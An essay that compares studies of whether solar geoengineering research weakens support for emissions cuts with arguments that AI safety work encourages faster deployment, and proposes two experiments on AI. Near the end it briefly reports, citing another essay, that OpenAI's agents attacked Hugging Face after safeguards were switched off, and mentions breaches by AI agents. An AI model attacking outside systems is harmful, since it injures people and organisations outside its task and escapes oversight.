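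Liking a page takes almost no effort, and the meaning of a like depends on the advertisement. Someone who likes the page after seeing an advertisement that promotes geoengineering may be interested in the technology, in cutting emissions, or in both. Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, which Wagner co-directed, helped pay for the work. This makes independent replication more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the work.

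Antoan and colleagues came closest to describing geoengineering as its researchers do. They randomly assigned 2,509 Americans to read a message about the need to cut emissions, a balanced message about geoengineering, both messages, or neither. Everyone then rated eight policies, including a carbon tax, subsidies for renewable energy and stricter fuel standards.

None of the messages significantly changed average support for the policies. Reading both raised it by 0.05 standard deviations, which would put the average reader above about 52% of the people who had read neither. But the geoengineering message did make people see the problem as harder to solve. They agreed more that, without emissions cuts, the world might have to use unproven and harmful technologies (by 0.20 standard deviations), and agreed less that technology could solve global warming without large cuts (by 0.14).

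### Why the results differ

The way geoengineering is described seems to matter most. Support for emissions cuts fell most clearly after people read a text that presented geoengineering as nearly a complete solution, while balanced texts that mentioned risks had little effect or slightly increased support. Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024) reports Wagner's view that extreme descriptions can weaken or strengthen support, while sensible ones do neither.

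Whether participants spent real money explains the pattern less neatly. In the two experiments that used real money, the German offset buyers bought somewhat more, while Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's donors gave about the same. Among the surveys that asked only for opinions, Cherry and colleagues found more support, Raimi and colleagues found less, and Fairbrother found no change. It is still useful that neither real-money experiment found a significant drop, because survey respondents can say they support a carbon tax without paying anything.

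Differences in study design account for some of the rest. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo found that none of the five most relevant earlier papers combined three features: hiding the purpose of the study, giving a comparison group some other text about climate change, and measuring behaviour. People who know a study is about climate change may give the answers they think the researchers want. Without a comparison text, an effect of thinking about climate change can look like an effect of reading about geoengineering.

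The results for particular kinds of reader are the least reliable. In the carbon tax survey, hearing about geoengineering increased support among egalitarian and communitarian people. Antoan and colleagues found hints of the opposite, with the most positive effects among people who weren't liberal or weren't worried about the climate. Support rose by 0.12 standard deviations among people with little or no concern about global warming, but the difference between them and everyone else was just short of statistical significance.

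People's roles may matter too. In a game by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), players acting as citizens didn't reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but players acting as policymakers expected them to, which discouraged the policymakers from using it. Officials who made the same mistake might reject a useful technology or delay research on it. The "policymakers" were ordinary participants, however, so the game doesn't show how real officials would treat emissions cuts.

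### Governments and industries

Nearly all of this evidence concerns members of the public, while the worry is mainly about governments and industries. Merk and colleagues acknowledged that politicians and interest groups might still do less to cut emissions because of geoengineering. Antoan and colleagues concluded that the worry shouldn't discourage research. In an online discussion of their paper, Olaf Corry, who studies international relations, called this "a huge leap". He noted that most Americans already favour faster emissions cuts, so public support evidently doesn't decide policy. He expected elites to have even more control over geoengineering than over emissions cuts.

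Douglas MacMartin, an engineer who studies geoengineering, agreed that polls are a poor guide to policy, citing American gun laws as an example. He still doubted that people would see geoengineering as a reason to stop cutting emissions, any more than drivers run red lights because they have airbags. Wagner, whose own experiment found little effect on the public, told Anthropocene Magazine that vested interests matter far more than public opinion.

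Researchers could test officials directly, as Malhotra, Monin and Tomz did with voluntary environmental programmes. None of the geoengineering studies that Antoan and colleagues or Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo review includes a similar test.

Models of governments don't settle how geoengineering would affect countries' emissions cuts. Lehmann (2023), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, models two blocs of countries that want different temperatures. Each can cool the planet or warm it, for example by releasing more greenhouse gases to counteract the other's cooling. Geoengineering could therefore raise emissions in a way that surveys of the public would not detect. But Lehmann uses the model to study whether agreements on temperature would last, not how far countries would cut emissions for their own sake, and considers the effect on those cuts uncertain.

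The best historical case for the worry is carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and buries it. Hamilton describes how governments and the coal industry used the promise of "clean coal" to justify new coal-fired plants. He says Australia and the United States spent billions of dollars promoting the technology. By 2011 companies and governments had cancelled or shelved large projects in Scotland, the Netherlands and Australia. Hamilton estimated that the world had probably lost a decade of emissions cuts because of the hype.

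His account shows that politicians used the technology as an excuse, but not that they would have acted without it. Australia and the United States had announced that they would not ratify the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty before they began promoting carbon capture, so the technology can't have caused that decision. Hamilton, like Wagner and Merk, also cites the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, who praised geoengineering as a cheap alternative to penalising Americans. But Gingrich was already campaigning against a bill to cap emissions, so the same doubt applies. The new coal plants are stronger evidence that the technology affected decisions, because Angela Merkel backed German ones expecting that they would eventually capture their carbon.

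Adaptation to climate change, such as building sea walls, is a more encouraging case. In the 1990s some environmentalists, including Al Gore, opposed discussing it because they feared it would distract from emissions cuts. Wagner and Merk point out that Gore and many others later accepted it, and that it became part of the 2015 Paris Agreement. But this acceptance doesn't show that adaptation had no effect on emissions cuts.

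Hamilton also discusses an objection from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who suggested that the prospects for serious emissions cuts were so poor after the failed 2009 Copenhagen summit that geoengineering could hardly make them worse. Hamilton replied that the European Union, China and California were making real efforts, and that Australia's carbon tax had barely passed, so a small loss of political will could undo a lot. Even after the experiments, Peeters (2025) argues in *Doubling down on emissions reductions* that relying on geoengineering, carbon removal and adaptation arguably deters emissions cuts.

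Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist who took part in the discussion with Corry, gave a different reason for thinking the danger had shrunk. Wind and solar power have become the cheapest sources of electricity, so he doubted that countries would return to coal and oil whatever people thought of geoengineering. Corry answered that existing investments, high short-term profits from oil and gas, and lobbying would keep fossil fuels in use even where they cost more. If MacCracken is right, cutting emissions takes less political will, so geoengineering could do less to weaken the effort. Corry's argument implies that the cuts still depend on decisions that geoengineering could give governments a plausible excuse to delay.

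## Which lessons from solar geoengineering carry over to AI

The climate experiments are relevant to the AI dispute only as far as the two cases are alike. The cases differ in who controls the risky activity and in what those people gain from the protection.

| | Solar geoengineering | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Risky activity | Burning fossil fuels | Building and releasing more capable AI |
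| Protection | Reflecting sunlight, which scientists have tried only on a small scale | Alignment, evaluations and monitoring, which companies already use |
| Who decides | Governments would decide on cooling, while countless firms and households affect emissions | A few companies decide on both, within any limits that governments set |
| Who profits from the activity | Fossil-fuel companies and people who use cheap energy | Developers, investors and customers |
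| Who bears the harm | People everywhere, including many who emit little | Customers and outsiders, including people who never use AI |
| Agreed alternative | Cutting emissions | None, because people disagree about slowing AI |
| Usual pace | Decades | Months |
| Evidence on reactions | Many experiments on the public, little on officials | Formal models, a laboratory race and the decisions that companies disclose |

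### Predictions about other people

The claim that geoengineering research will delay emissions cuts is a prediction about what voters, politicians and oil companies will do. Wei Dai's warning about fixing visible AI problems is a similar prediction about executives and officials. It's easy to be overconfident in such predictions if you already distrust the people concerned. Wagner and Zizzamia compare environmentalists who dismiss technical fixes with economists who dismiss welfare, since both assume that people will behave badly once the consequences become less severe.

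Some critics would object to the protection whether or not it made people complacent. Wagner and Zizzamia describe environmentalists who reject any fix that leaves the existing economic order in place. *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) makes a similar complaint about AI, warning that companies could promote racist predictive policing, or software that keeps gig workers' pay low, as "safe AI". An experiment on complacency wouldn't answer these critics, because they object to who stays in charge.

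Companies can also exploit the research whatever the public thinks. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public argument about AI in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a National Academy of Sciences meeting he had just attended. He said the consensus there was that sunlight-reflecting systems were too dangerous to develop, and that participants worried less about side effects than about fossil-fuel companies using the systems as leverage to keep burning carbon.

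Even if solar geoengineering cooled the planet and cost less than clean energy, the carbon dioxide left in the air would keep making the oceans more acidic, so low cost alone doesn't make it a good substitute. A method that removes an AI model's visible faults but leaves hidden ones is similarly incomplete. In both cases, companies can exploit a partial protection most easily when it looks complete.

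### Whether ignorance is the greater hazard

Defenders of research in both fields reply that not knowing is more dangerous. In April 2021, a small outdoor experiment in Sweden that would have released tiny amounts of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere was postponed because of pressure from Indigenous and environmental groups. Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker (2021) defended such work in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, an article for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. They feared that without research, governments panicking about climate damage would use an untested technology.

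Their best example is ocean iron fertilisation, which means adding iron to the sea so that algae grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the depths when they die. When scientists proposed it in 1988, it looked like a complete, if risky, answer to global warming. Critics warned that field tests would distract people from emissions cuts. More than a dozen tests followed, and they raised doubts about the method's effectiveness and concerns about its side effects. Policymakers and funders then turned to other ways of removing carbon. A later study found that even among experts who wanted to combine several kinds of carbon removal, fewer than 10% would include iron fertilisation.

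Bodansky and Parker also cite the United Kingdom, where a 2009 Royal Society report recommended spending £100 million on research. The government funded three solar geoengineering projects, which ended in 2014, and didn't renew them. British emissions fell by more than 30% after the report, and in 2019 the country set a legally binding net-zero target. Bodansky and Parker admit that nobody knows what Britain would have done without the research. The British case is also a weak test, because three short projects gave ministers little they could have offered in place of emissions cuts.

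In *Solar Climate Intervention* (Aldy and McLaren, 2021), Duncan McLaren replied that Bodansky and Parker had set up a false choice between restricting research and extending it, when countries could regulate it together. Joseph Aldy, in a separate reply, supported the research and suggested that talk of blocking sunlight could serve as an "awful action alert" that would frighten people into doing more about emissions.

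The iron example carries over well to AI research that looks for faults. When Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability, they gave people a reason to trust those benchmarks less. The example carries over badly to a developer's work on its own model. A scientist who finds that iron stores little carbon can publish the result and move on, while a developer that finds a serious fault has a commercial reason to fix it and release the model. McLaren's point about regulation therefore matters even more for AI, since an outside evaluator can report that a safeguard failed without losing a sale.

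### Where the comparison breaks down

Reflecting sunlight doesn't make petrol more useful, so an oil company would gain from geoengineering only if it kept people buying petrol. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* considers the largest oil companies, with annual profits of $10 billion to $25 billion each, among those who might want geoengineering, because other climate policies could eliminate their market.

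Alignment research can help an AI company politically too, but it also improves what the company sells, as RLHF did. Andrew Critch argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that when companies get better at making AI do what people want, they almost immediately use that progress to ship products faster and build better tools for their own developers. Suppose a training method halves the failures per task, and the better product attracts 60% more use. The extra use cancels 60% of the reduction in failures even if nobody feels safer, and a survey of attitudes would not measure this effect.

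The companies that do much of the AI safety work also take the risks. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Scott Alexander imagines Exxon and Greenpeace going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community", and compares this to AI safety. People worried about AI safety helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexander still sees little reason to turn against the companies. He argues that a campaign to shame them would most hurt the ones that respond to shame, giving the lead to rivals that care less, and that safety researchers would risk losing funding and access to the newest models. Environmental groups rarely face this dilemma, because they don't need an oil company's permission to study the climate.

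This closeness leaves outsiders less time to react. Large-scale geoengineering would affect the weather almost everywhere, so a country that tried it would face resistance from others. Even a moratorium, as Just Security points out, depends on states agreeing to it and having somewhere to negotiate it. An AI company can put a new safety method into its next release without asking another country, and often without asking its own government.

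The concentration of AI development also has an advantage, because it might make AI easier to control than climate change, at least for now. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by a writer who has spent most of their career on climate change, points out that climate policy has to deal with billions of emitters, while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI.

The same writer notes that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, which makes it harder to argue for restraint with AI. Most climate researchers agree that cutting emissions comes first, so they can treat any fall in support for it as a loss. But people disagree about whether AI should slow down, and someone who becomes less keen on a slowdown after hearing about a good safeguard may be responding sensibly to a smaller danger. Similar substitution is normal in climate policy. Aldy points out that solar panels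 reduce the emissions that energy efficiency can save, and few people object. A critic of AI safety research therefore has to show that support for restraint fell by more than the safeguard justified.

### Whether to delay the research

*The case for delaying solar geoengineering research*, a post by John Halstead on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed putting off the research until about the middle of the century. Halstead thought countries would use the technology only after roughly 4°C of warming, because all the major powers would have to agree on the weather and some, such as Russia, might gain from moderate warming. He estimated that this was at least 50 years away even on the highest emissions path, so waiting would still leave 20 years to prepare. He also argued that earlier research would weaken the commitment to emissions cuts and might uncover dangerous ways to alter the weather.

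One reader replied that this reasoning would also rule out safety research on AGI, which might not be needed for decades either, could lead people to underrate the danger, and could speed up a technology that nobody can control. The reader thought both problems were complex enough to need an early start.

Halstead answered that if the cases were alike, he would favour delaying AI safety research too. He thought they differed because some people saw a real chance of AGI within 20 years, and because AI safety research seemed to have minimal downsides. He had never seen anyone give complacency as a reason not to do the research.

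His point about timing is stronger now. Geoengineering researchers can wait because no country is using the technology, but companies release new AI models every few months, and customers need safeguards on the models they already have. Anyone who wants to delay safety work therefore has to show that companies would delay their models too. His point about downsides holds up less well now, because Wei Dai, Cappelen and colleagues, and others have since argued at length that safety work can make things worse.

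Climate policy also shows that holding back a protection can do harm. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, adaptation, which many campaigners once treated as surrender, arrived late in many of the places that needed it most and is still underfunded.

The essay also questions whether disasters lead to restraint. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 changed climate policy on anything like the scale of the problem. The essay describes a similar pattern after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when shock gave way to the explanation that the company had deliberately switched off its safeguards. The climbing argument relies on the hope that early AI failures will prevent larger ones later, and these cases count against that hope. The essay may be too pessimistic about the attack, though, since OpenAI paused some of its training and breaches by AI agents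 helped prompt new state laws.

### What the climate results imply

The mixed results on geoengineering should make people less confident that news of safer AI breeds complacency, unless they have a reason to think AI will be different. Balanced descriptions of the technology barely changed public support for emissions cuts, although the same claim about geoengineering had sounded just as plausible.

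Research on how people react to solar geoengineering is probably a better guide to how they take news of a dangerous AI ability than to how they take news of a fix. Wagner and Zizzamia suggest that hearing about solar geoengineering might increase support for climate action because people think it won't work, find it crazy or immoral, or take it as a sign of how bad things have become. An update that makes an AI assistant more reliable is unlikely to provoke any of these reactions.

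A fix may also fail to address the public's main worries. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were concerned about job losses and 27% about misaligned AI going rogue, the least common concern. People who fear for their jobs have little reason to be reassured by a better-behaved model, and might worry more.

The results provide much less evidence about companies and governments. Bodansky and Parker concede that experts and policymakers may respond differently from the members of the public in the experiments. An executive who sees a lower failure rate can bring a launch forward even if public opinion doesn't change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* urges similar care about competition. Researchers would have to establish how competition affects testing and launch dates in each setting.

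### Two experiments to run on AI

The German experiment on carbon offsets could be adapted to AI. Researchers would give each participant $10 and randomly assign them one of three texts. The first would describe the dangers of AI agents. The second would also describe a working safeguard and its limits. The third would instead say more about the dangers, to match the second in length. As in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's study, everyone would also read about unrelated subjects to disguise the experiment's purpose.

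There are no certificates for AI restraint like those for carbon emissions, so participants could instead keep the money, give it to a group campaigning for compulsory outside tests of AI models, or give it to a group campaigning against new AI laws. Offering both groups matters because people disagree about whether AI needs more regulation. Suppose participants who read more about the dangers give the first group an average of $2.20 more than the second, while those who read about the safeguard give it $1.70 more. Reading about the safeguard would then have reduced this difference by 50 cents per person.

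The sample would have to be large. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's sample could rule out only a fall of about a third or more in the number of climate donors. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many people, or roughly 9,000. A separate sample of legislators' staff and managers who buy AI systems would be much smaller, but it would start to fill the gap that the climate studies left.

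The cooling game played by groups of three students could be adapted into a race between three AI developers. In each round, every player would choose a speed from 0 to 10. Going faster would earn the player more money and a better chance of a final prize, but each unit of speed would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that wiped out everyone's earnings. After five rounds, some groups would receive a safeguard that halved the risk added by each unit of speed.

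If all three players chose a speed of 4 without the safeguard, the chance of disaster would be 6% per round. The safeguard would cut it to 3% if they stayed at 4. If they all sped up to 6, the chance would be 4.5%, offsetting half of the safeguard's benefit, and at 8 it would be back to 6%. The two-speed race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran did not allow responses like these.

Other groups would get a safeguard that also raised the profit from each unit of speed, as alignment can. A third set would get the higher profit without the safeguard, and a fourth would get neither. If players rose to a speed of 5 with the plain safeguard and 7 with the profitable one, the offsets would be 25% and 75%, and most of the increase in speed would have come from the better product. Each of the four versions would use 40 groups, as many as the whole climate game had, for a total of 480 players.

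Students risking a few dollars represent executives poorly, so researchers should also recruit product managers and safety staff from technology companies. The game would still leave out investors and lobbyists. But if the offset were large only when the safeguard raised profits, safety researchers would have a practical reason to favour methods that make a model safer without making it easier to sell.
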